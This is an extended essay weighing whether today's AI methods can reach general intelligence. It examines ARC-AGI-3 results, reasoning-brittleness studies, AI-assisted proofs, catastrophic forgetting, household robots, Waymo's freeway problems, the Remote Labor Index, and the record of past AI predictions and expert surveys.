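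With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 of the organizers' private games. Human testers received far less, about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

Developers can train models on the public games and build more like them. Chollet allowed for this when he predicted that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". A commenter in the online discussion *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as saying it took half that time. Such training presumably teaches a model how to explore a game, but it still has to work out the rules of each private game.

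A competition entry gives some idea of how a model can solve unfamiliar problems without retraining. In Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, an openly available language model tests a guess about a game's rules with a few moves, then records in a file whether the guess was confirmed or ruled out. The files remain when the model's prompt fills up and it starts a new one. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, although one entry used weights that reinforcement learning had improved beforehand.

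Chollet has partly changed his view as scores have risen. He called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase", and wrote in January 2025 that passing the first version of the test showed some real ability to adapt, though not how much. ARC Prize, the foundation he helped start, says Astra is a step change but not AGI. The foundation's games always respond in the same way to the same action and have a definite end, unlike most of life. Its position predates the jump in scores. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, had already said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that mastering them would not prove AGI.

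In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that a language model now builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he has long said AI needs. He says the main unknown is how robust this ability is.

### Evidence of brittleness

Marcus has reason to ask whether today's systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. The added remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

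The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple. It used puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. Another was a river crossing with a small boat and rules about who may be left with whom.

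"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write out long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, with similar models that do not. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond some level of difficulty both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

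A quick reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), found a serious mistake in the study. River crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the study marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that listing all 32,767 moves for 15 disks would exceed the models' output limit. When he instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one.

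The limit on output length cannot explain all the failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests and found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could give the solution in stages. But the models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of people when the tests used only puzzles that have a solution.

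Small slips could account for much of the collapse, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot correct itself completes five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Its success rate would fall sharply even though it understood the puzzle equally well at every size. Accumulating errors would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

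Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They asked for one move at a time and sampled several answers until one was clearly more common than the others. The model made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so this is not evidence that the model could have organized the task itself. But it suggests that earlier failures on the puzzle came from unreliable execution, which people can engineer around.

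The Tower of Hanoi is an odd test of novelty because its solution is in many textbooks. The more relevant finding in the Apple study is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about five in a solvable river crossing puzzle with three pairs. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few such crossings in training.

These models are old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. In spring 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the same kinds of mistake recurred. A few months later their successors were finishing most of the games. The critics described real weaknesses but were too quick to assume they were permanent.

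### The mathematics of 2026

An unsolved problem is a good test of novelty because a model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody has written. But the model can still have help from people, who set the agenda and supply the first strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The amount of help varies a lot from one result to the next.

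On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge contributed a good deal, guiding the approach until, in words that Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The proof is new, but some of its ideas may be Alpöge's.

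People contributed much less to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That rate is more impressive than it may sound, because these were research problems and people did little more than choose them. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

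The third case is the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space moves almost every line but leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain broad type on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of that space in place. In December, an internal Anthropic model found an operator that does not. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the five-page argument, and a formal version passed computer checks. So the model found the main idea, while people chose the question and examined the answer.

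OpenAI's model proved in September that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, but the origin of its method is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Does a proof like this contain a new idea?

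A result from May 2026 is easier to examine because its main idea fits in a few paragraphs. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, nearly every point has four neighbours one unit away. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n such pairs.

A different choice of unit gives more pairs. If the unit is five grid squares, the point (0, 0) is one unit from (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and nine other points, so each point has 12 neighbours and there are about 6n pairs. If the unit is the square root of 1,105, there are 32 neighbours, because 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17 and each of these primes doubles the number of ways to write the product as a sum of two squares. More primes of the right type give more neighbours, but each new prime is larger than the last, so the distances get longer and the grid has to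 grow faster and faster to contain them. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more pairs, meaning that for any fixed power of n above 1, such as n¹·⁰¹, the number of pairs stays below that power once n is large enough.

An OpenAI model disproved this. Points on a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger and larger number systems, whose members can also be placed in the plane. In the larger systems, the same small primes split into more factors, so the number of neighbours keeps multiplying without larger primes.

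The number of points grows too, but not fast enough to cancel the gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that each step up doubles the number of neighbours per point and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. In a set of n points, each point then has about n⁰·¹ neighbours, so the number of pairs grows like n¹·¹, which contradicts the conjecture. The true exponent is smaller, but any fixed exponent above 1 would contradict it too.

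The proof's ingredients were already known. Erdős had used the grid, and number theorists had known since the 1960s that suitable number systems exist. The new idea was to use those number systems to improve on the grid, which nobody had managed in eighty years. Most specialists had expected the conjecture to be true. The proof can be called recombination, but so can much of the best human mathematics, so being limited to recombination would not make a method unsuitable for general AI. However, both the question and the concepts used to answer it were old, and the proof gives no sign that a model could have come up with either.

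### Is mathematics a special case?

Marcus expects models like Astra to do best where answers can be checked, and to run into many problems with open-ended work. LeCun makes a similar exception for mathematics and software, where a checker can supply rewards during training and later pick out the good attempts.

But a checker only rejects failed attempts, so having one doesn't explain how the model found the right attempt. A model that proposed proofs at random would almost never succeed, however many it tried. A model that succeeds must already be good at guessing what might work on a problem nobody has solved. Checking by computer also wasn't essential in every case, because nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

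The ARC-AGI-3 results are also evidence against treating mathematics as a complete exception. The games supply no statement to prove, and players must work out the goal themselves. But feedback is quick and reliable, because every action has a visible and repeatable effect. The evidence that today's systems can solve unfamiliar problems is therefore strong where feedback is quick and clear, and much weaker where it is slow or a matter of judgment, as it was for the evaluations that models designed for METR.

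Nobody has properly tested whether today's systems can invent concepts, either. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* that Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says today's models cannot make the mental leap to a new idea. That was in August, before most of the results above, but none of them clearly refutes him. In each one, a person had posed the question using concepts that already existed. ARC Prize calls this shortfall the "invention gap" and plans to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

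A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. If it did, and no later text had leaked into the training data, that would be strong evidence that such models can solve problems unlike those they were trained on. Failure would be weaker evidence that they can't, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the model might be too weak to do physics at all.

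## Whether today's systems can learn on the job and act in the physical world

A new employee at a small company might take a month to learn which customers always pay late and which of the manager's urgent requests can wait. The employee still remembers this a year later, though most of it was never written down. People often learn this way, from little experience, in homes and streets where nobody has listed the rules. Sutton doubts that language models can do the same while their weights stay fixed after release, and LeCun thinks they understand too little about the physical world.

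Both are right that today's systems do these things worse than people. But that doesn't establish the unsuitability claim, which is that today's methods can never do them well enough for general AI. A weakness that shrinks with each generation of models counts against that claim, though one that stayed the same size while everything else improved would support it.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

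Developers could keep training a model on new data from its use after release. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases makes a network worse at old ones. This can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. A developer then trains it only on a new case, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Because the second input is 0, gradient descent changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The network now gets the new case right but answers 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

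Weights of 3 and −1 would get both cases right, and gradient descent finds them if the developer alternates between the two cases during training. So the network could fit both. It forgot the first case because nothing in the second training session penalized errors on it.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, and then sums that include a two. The network began getting the first set wrong almost as soon as they started teaching it the second.

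Large models are less prone to forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that most research on forgetting used fairly small networks trained from scratch, and that pretraining reduces the problem without eliminating it. Pretraining probably helps because the model already has most of what a new task requires, so its weights need to change less.

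The standard remedy is replay, mixing old examples with the new ones. Researchers are still refining it. *FOREVER* (2026) borrows from the curve psychologists use to describe human forgetting, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) studies replay with material the model generates itself.

### Learning without changing the weights

Most products avoid forgetting by leaving the weights alone and giving the model information in other ways.

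The simplest way to let a model learn on the job is to give it a long prompt. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026, accepts up to a million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. That is roughly 750,000 words, or about five working weeks if an office worker reads, writes and hears 30,000 words a day. Once the prompt is full, something has to be removed before more can be added.

The model can also keep notes in files and read them later. For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a game in which players build a deck of cards as they go. Giving the models files for lasting notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as it improved those of Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship. So models seem to get better at using notes as they advance. This lends some support to the commenter who told Byrnes that a good note could pass on what a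 model had just understood. But the lessons of a card game are fairly easy to put into words, and Byrnes's doubt was about whole subjects, such as linear algebra, that the model had never learned.

With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. This works well for facts such as a customer's address, but less well for lessons that also apply to cases they don't mention. For example, a model might write a note that Norwegian invoices need a second signature because the auditors complained. A later search for "Danish receipts" may not find that note, even though the auditors would complain about those too.

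The last workaround is to wait for the next model. Developers train new versions every few months, and these can include more recent events. That keeps the models' general knowledge fairly current, but it does little to give them what an employee learns on the job, which is about one company and often confidential.

Companies also have reasons besides forgetting to keep the weights fixed. A separate set of weights for every customer would be expensive, and a shared set could leak one customer's secrets to another. Users can also train a system to behave badly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. So the fact that products don't learn lastingly from their users is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

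### Experiments that do change the weights

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested a more selective kind of training in October 2025. They used a language model with a large table of extra memory, where each token uses only a few entries. To teach the model new facts from quiz questions, they changed only the entries that those facts used much more than ordinary text does. They then measured how far the model's score fell on a different set of questions that it could answer before the training.

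| What the training could change | Fall in the score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A small add-on set of weights | 71% |
| Only the memory entries specific to the new facts | 11% |

The model learned the new facts roughly as well in the last case as in the first, so most of the forgetting was avoidable, at least for facts of this kind.

Another problem is that a model can train on a passage without learning much from it. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model on short passages and then tested it on them without showing it the text. Training on the passage alone raised its score from 32.7% to only 33.5%. When the model first wrote out what followed from the passage and trained on that as well, it scored 39.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for writing more useful training material, which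 raised the score to 47%. However, its answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on later ones.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, also at MIT, found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to copy examples, even when both teach the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to change the model less.

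All three experiments used gradient descent on ordinary neural networks, and each improved lasting learning. These results fit the view that today's methods learn this way badly so far much better than the view that they can't do it at all. But none of the experiments tested learning a job over several months, which requires much more than remembering quiz answers.

### How much data a child needs

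A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. By this measure, language models learn far less efficiently than children.

LeCun prefers to count everything a child sees. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He has given the arithmetic in earlier talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice the 60 trillion or so in Llama 3's training text. LeCun has also used ten bytes a second per fibre, which would give the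 child about 19 times as much data as Llama 3.

So the model received 110,000 times as much data as the child if we count words, but somewhat less than the child if we count bytes. We can't infer much about efficiency from either comparison. Most of the bytes from a child's eyes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, while text contains knowledge that people have already condensed. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so a large volume of visual data can't be essential.

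Both counts also leave out evolution. A foal can stand within a couple of hours of birth, long before it could have learned how from experience. Human babies are far less capable at first, but evolution gave their brains a head start too. A language model starts from random weights, so its training has to supply some of what evolution gives a child, in addition to what the child learns.

Llama 3 also learned several languages, a good deal of law and medicine, and how to program, which few 13-year-olds can match. A fairer comparison would train a model on only about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer. The best entries do well on grammar tests but fall well short of a 13-year-old in conversation. People therefore do seem to learn more from the same number of words,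 but for grammar their advantage is much smaller than a factor of 110,000.

### The teenager who learns to drive

LeCun often contrasts machines with a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours. If the teenager needs 50 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, they will have driven 1,500 miles. The driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, have driven 270 million miles, 180,000 times as many.

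Most of those miles were passenger service rather than practice. The cars also had a much better safety record than teenage drivers. Waymo (2026) estimated in September that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries over that distance. City driving means coping with cyclists, double-parked vans and people who step out without looking, so today's methods can handle at least one messy part of the physical world.

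The cars are much worse than the teenager at applying what they have learned in new places and situations. Someone who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive in Miami the next day. Waymo tests its cars in phases before it opens in a new city, and it had reached 15 cities by November, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Roadworks are the clearest example. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides in several markets while it updated its software to handle construction zones, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports. Six months later, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California barred the company from freeways on 11 November,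 and Paoletto quotes the regulator's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every area that had them, of which there were only five according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Nobody was hurt in the construction incidents, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. But a person who had driven into one closed road probably wouldn't need to be corrected again when the cones were arranged differently. Waymo's engineers knew about the problem and had months to fix it, as well as a strong commercial reason to do so. This supports Sutton's point that nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything it will meet.

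### The household robot and the cat

LeCun also asks why no robot can do the housework. *π0.5* (2025), from the robot software company Physical Intelligence, explains that the hardest part is coping with unfamiliar surroundings, not agility. Robots can already dance and do acrobatics, but they have much more trouble with a simple task in a new home, where every object is different and in a different place.

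Demonstrations in a prepared room prove little. In June 2026 a Chinese robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, but Shen and Du (2026) note in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that it did so in a model apartment. Its maker had sent the first 100 robots for testing in households.

A more informative test came from the American company Figure, which in September had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, counting only those in which they finished the whole task, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9%. Supporters of today's methods would expect this large gain from more data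 of the right kind. But the robots still failed in nearly half the trials, and experts told CBS News, for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that wide adoption will take years.

Robots like Figure's run on models trained to control robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested whether a general language model could control a robot without that training. They gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, the model received pictures of the scene and readings from the gripper. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from lying on the ground.

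A walking robot needs about 83 commands a second, while a language model can give only one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the models produced each command, so slowness does not explain their poor results. The models did much better when they could delegate the movements to a second network trained to control robots, though that network usually did even better on its own.

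In the study, older and newer models did about equally well on their first try at games such as keeping a ball in the air with two flippers. The newer models improved much more on later tries, after seeing what had gone wrong, so they were learning on the job, though only within a single session.

Models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 64.9% for that model on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Real kitchens are harder to work in than simulated ones, but such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit.

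LeCun also likes to compare today's models with a cat, which can judge a leap onto a shelf it has never seen. The models cannot make a robot do the same. However, general AI as defined here has to do most intellectual tasks, and a completely paralysed person can do nearly all of these, while a cat can do none. The comparison therefore counts against today's methods only if intellectual work depends on the same understanding of space and objects. Some of it, such as designing a building, clearly does.

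### The Remote Labor Index

Paid work that people do on a computer is a good place to look for that dependence. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video, music and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

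The July figures below come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic.

| Results published | Agent or model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (the best at the time) | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
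| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the increase. By July the testers were also giving each agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize its work. But today's methods already include additions of this kind, and a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months does not suggest that these methods are reaching a limit.

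In October 2025, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some had several of these faults. One agent supplied eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at something or trying it out.

That was still a problem in July. One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A client would notice this on opening the 3D file, but an automated judge often missed such flaws. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety blames a weak grasp of professional software, which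 the judge shares with the agents it grades. Udari Sehwag, who helped create the index, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* that nobody will pay for a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions.

Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. On some programming and digital art projects, they could do in minutes what would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and at trying out a game in real time, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. So the failures have more to do with seeing, hearing and handling things than with the amount of work. LeCun would expect roughly this pattern, though the gap seems to be closing, judging by the scores. Fable 5.2 may have overcome some of the July failures, since it completes far more of the projects than any model tested then.

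The index provides much less evidence on Sutton's objection. It leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Every project also comes with full instructions and does not build on earlier ones. A human freelancer on a tenth job for the same client knows what the client disliked about the first nine, but no project in the index rewards an agent for remembering such feedback.

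## How past predictions have fared, and what counts as the same method

Since the 1950s, critics of AI have often treated weaknesses like these as permanent limits, and enthusiasts have often expected them to disappear within a few years. This leaves many old predictions to check.

Simply counting hits and misses would be misleading, because the form of a prediction limits how it can turn out. A single machine can refute the claim that machines will never do something, but waiting can't confirm it. The claim that they eventually will can only come true or stay open. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 2* wrote that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. A count would therefore show only failures for people who say "never" and only successes for people who say "some day", even if their judgment is equally good. Dated predictions are fairer, since both optimists and skeptics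 can turn out wrong.

### Predictions of limits

The perceptron was an early neural network with many small detectors, each covering part of a picture. Each detector that fired added a fixed positive or negative amount to a total, and the perceptron output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that if every detector covers only a small area, no choice of amounts allows a perceptron to determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

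Their proof uses four long figures that differ only at the ends. The original is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces. Suppose the original scores 1 below the threshold. Changing either end alone must then raise the score by more than 1, say by 2. No detector covers both ends, so changing both raises the score by 4, to 3 above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

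Many readers of Minsky and Papert's 1969 book concluded that neural networks were hopeless. The usual example of a single layer's limits is "one or the other, but not both", which it cannot compute from two inputs. A network with an extra layer can, using one unit that detects "at least one", another that detects "both", and an output that fires only when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew this in 1969. Minsky and Papert also denied that they opposed machines that learn ("Exactly the contrary!"). In *One AI or Many?*, Papert later joked about the book's reputation by casting himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

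But Minsky and Papert also judged that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", which went well beyond their theorem. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. The theorem still holds, but the prediction failed badly, since every leading language model is a many-layered network trained by gradient descent.

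In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could handle only two. Significant progress on the other two, where he placed chess, would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort". His short-term forecast was good, because the chess champion that AI researchers had promised for the late 1960s did not appear. He lost a game to a program in 1967 but complained, fairly, that he had never said computers would not play chess.

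His claim about computers did worse and turned out to be wrong. Deep Blue's chips were special, but they were still digital electronics, and a phone can now run a program that beats any human chess player. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, nevertheless call Dreyfus's work very prescient, especially about how much human thinking depends on context and unconscious processes. Dreyfus said in 2007 that he had won, since researchers had given up on capturing intelligence in hand-written rules, and he was right about the rules. His short-term forecast deserves somewhat less credit, because anyone who says "not yet" every year will be right until the year the advance comes.

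Pat Hayes, a pioneer of representing knowledge in logic, made a more general claim to the blogger Alexander Kruel, who interviewed AI experts in 2011 and 2012. Hayes said that a learning machine is the same thing after it has learned something as it was before. "When we learn, we get more informed, but not more intelligent", he said, and he thought the same was true of machines. This is true of a training procedure such as gradient descent, which does not change as it runs, but it is clearly false of the network GPT-3, which gained the ability to learn from its prompt through training. The claim is doubtful even for people. In a 2018 review of studies covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points.

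In October 2015, an AI graduate student made several checkable claims in Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*. If a system had learned to tell Jeeps from golf carts, the student wrote, people would want it to work out which could carry more computer chips, but "existing AI techniques rule out such generalization". Any good language model can now do this. The student also wrote that "nobody's really trying to create a general AI", apart from a fringe whose work was rarely impressive. DeepMind was already trying, and OpenAI opened two months later. But the student also predicted that nobody would create intelligence by "accidentally zapping a robot", and that it would take thousands of researchers decades of work. Thousands of researchers have since worked on it, and nothing since 2015 counts against the prediction about accidents.

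On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave an unusually clear example of something he thought a model couldn't learn from text. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this". Before the end of the year, GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, could correctly say what happens to the object. The information LeCun thought was missing from text was therefore there, though the model's answer doesn't show that it understood tables as a person does.

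Marcus has a better record, partly because he tends to predict what the next system will do. In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, he published seven predictions about it. He expected it to be "reckless and hard to control", to keep making things up fluently and to reason unreliably, and he was largely right. He also thought that nobody would be able to connect its output reliably to other programs, but OpenAI released a feature for this in June 2023, and such connections are now routine.

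He had made a longer-term bet in May 2022, offering Elon Musk $100,000 if AI could do three of five things by 2029. The five were following a film, reliably answering questions about a novel, being able to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning any published proof into a form that a computer can check. AI seems most likely to succeed at the proof task, since it now writes computer-checked proofs millions of lines long, though converting any proof in the literature is a different task. It seems unlikely to succeed at the cooking task soon, since robots still fail nearly half the time at tidying unfamiliar homes.

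### Predictions of success

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That prediction is now 41 years overdue. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both predictions came true nearly thirty years late. A program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s, in 1996, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

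Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote "Perceptrons", was no better at predicting success. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come "next year, within two years". Two years later, leading models were scoring below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

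These examples are all famous, and people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', so the experts disagreed about as much as the non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of feedback. Someone who predicts general AI in twenty years learns almost nothing about the prediction's accuracy for two decades, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained.

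They also distinguish problems that can be solved by hard work from those that need a new idea, whose solutions are much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved in 2014 and which Alpöge and Claude proved twelve years later.

Some optimists have predicted well. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions in his 1999 book, the results were surprisingly good, though Kurzweil's own marking was much too generous.

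Predictions about self-driving cars have varied in accuracy. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could use them. Waymo began giving rides to selected families in Phoenix in 2017, with an employee at the wheel, and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in 2020. Brin was right if the 2017 rides count, but three years early if the service had to be driverless and open to the public. Musk said in April 2019 that he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla had none in 2020, and began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

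The optimists often predicted correctly what machines would do, but they usually got the timing wrong. This is a reason to distrust their dates, but it does little to support the unsuitability claim, which is about what today's methods can ever do.

### What surveys of experts can tell us

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing famous examples, but they measure opinion, and the answers depend on who replies and what they are asked. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 people Kruel interviewed, 20 of whom gave full numerical answers about when human-level AI would arrive. Kruel contacted researchers with an email, reproduced in Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), that described an informal interview for a community blog. Some declined, including one who said he was a roboticist, not a futurist. AI Impacts classes 10 of the 27 people with usable predictions as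 AGI researchers, a far higher share than in the field as a whole.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, conducted in 2023 and early 2024. All of them took the danger at least somewhat seriously, but nobody was available from MIRI, an organization known for its pessimism. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

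| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, if nothing halts progress? | Medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 |
| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2023–2024 | Will the first human-level AI be roughly a scaled-up language model, with tweaks? | 7 roughly yes, 4 roughly no |
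| AAAI, published 2025 | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century? | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

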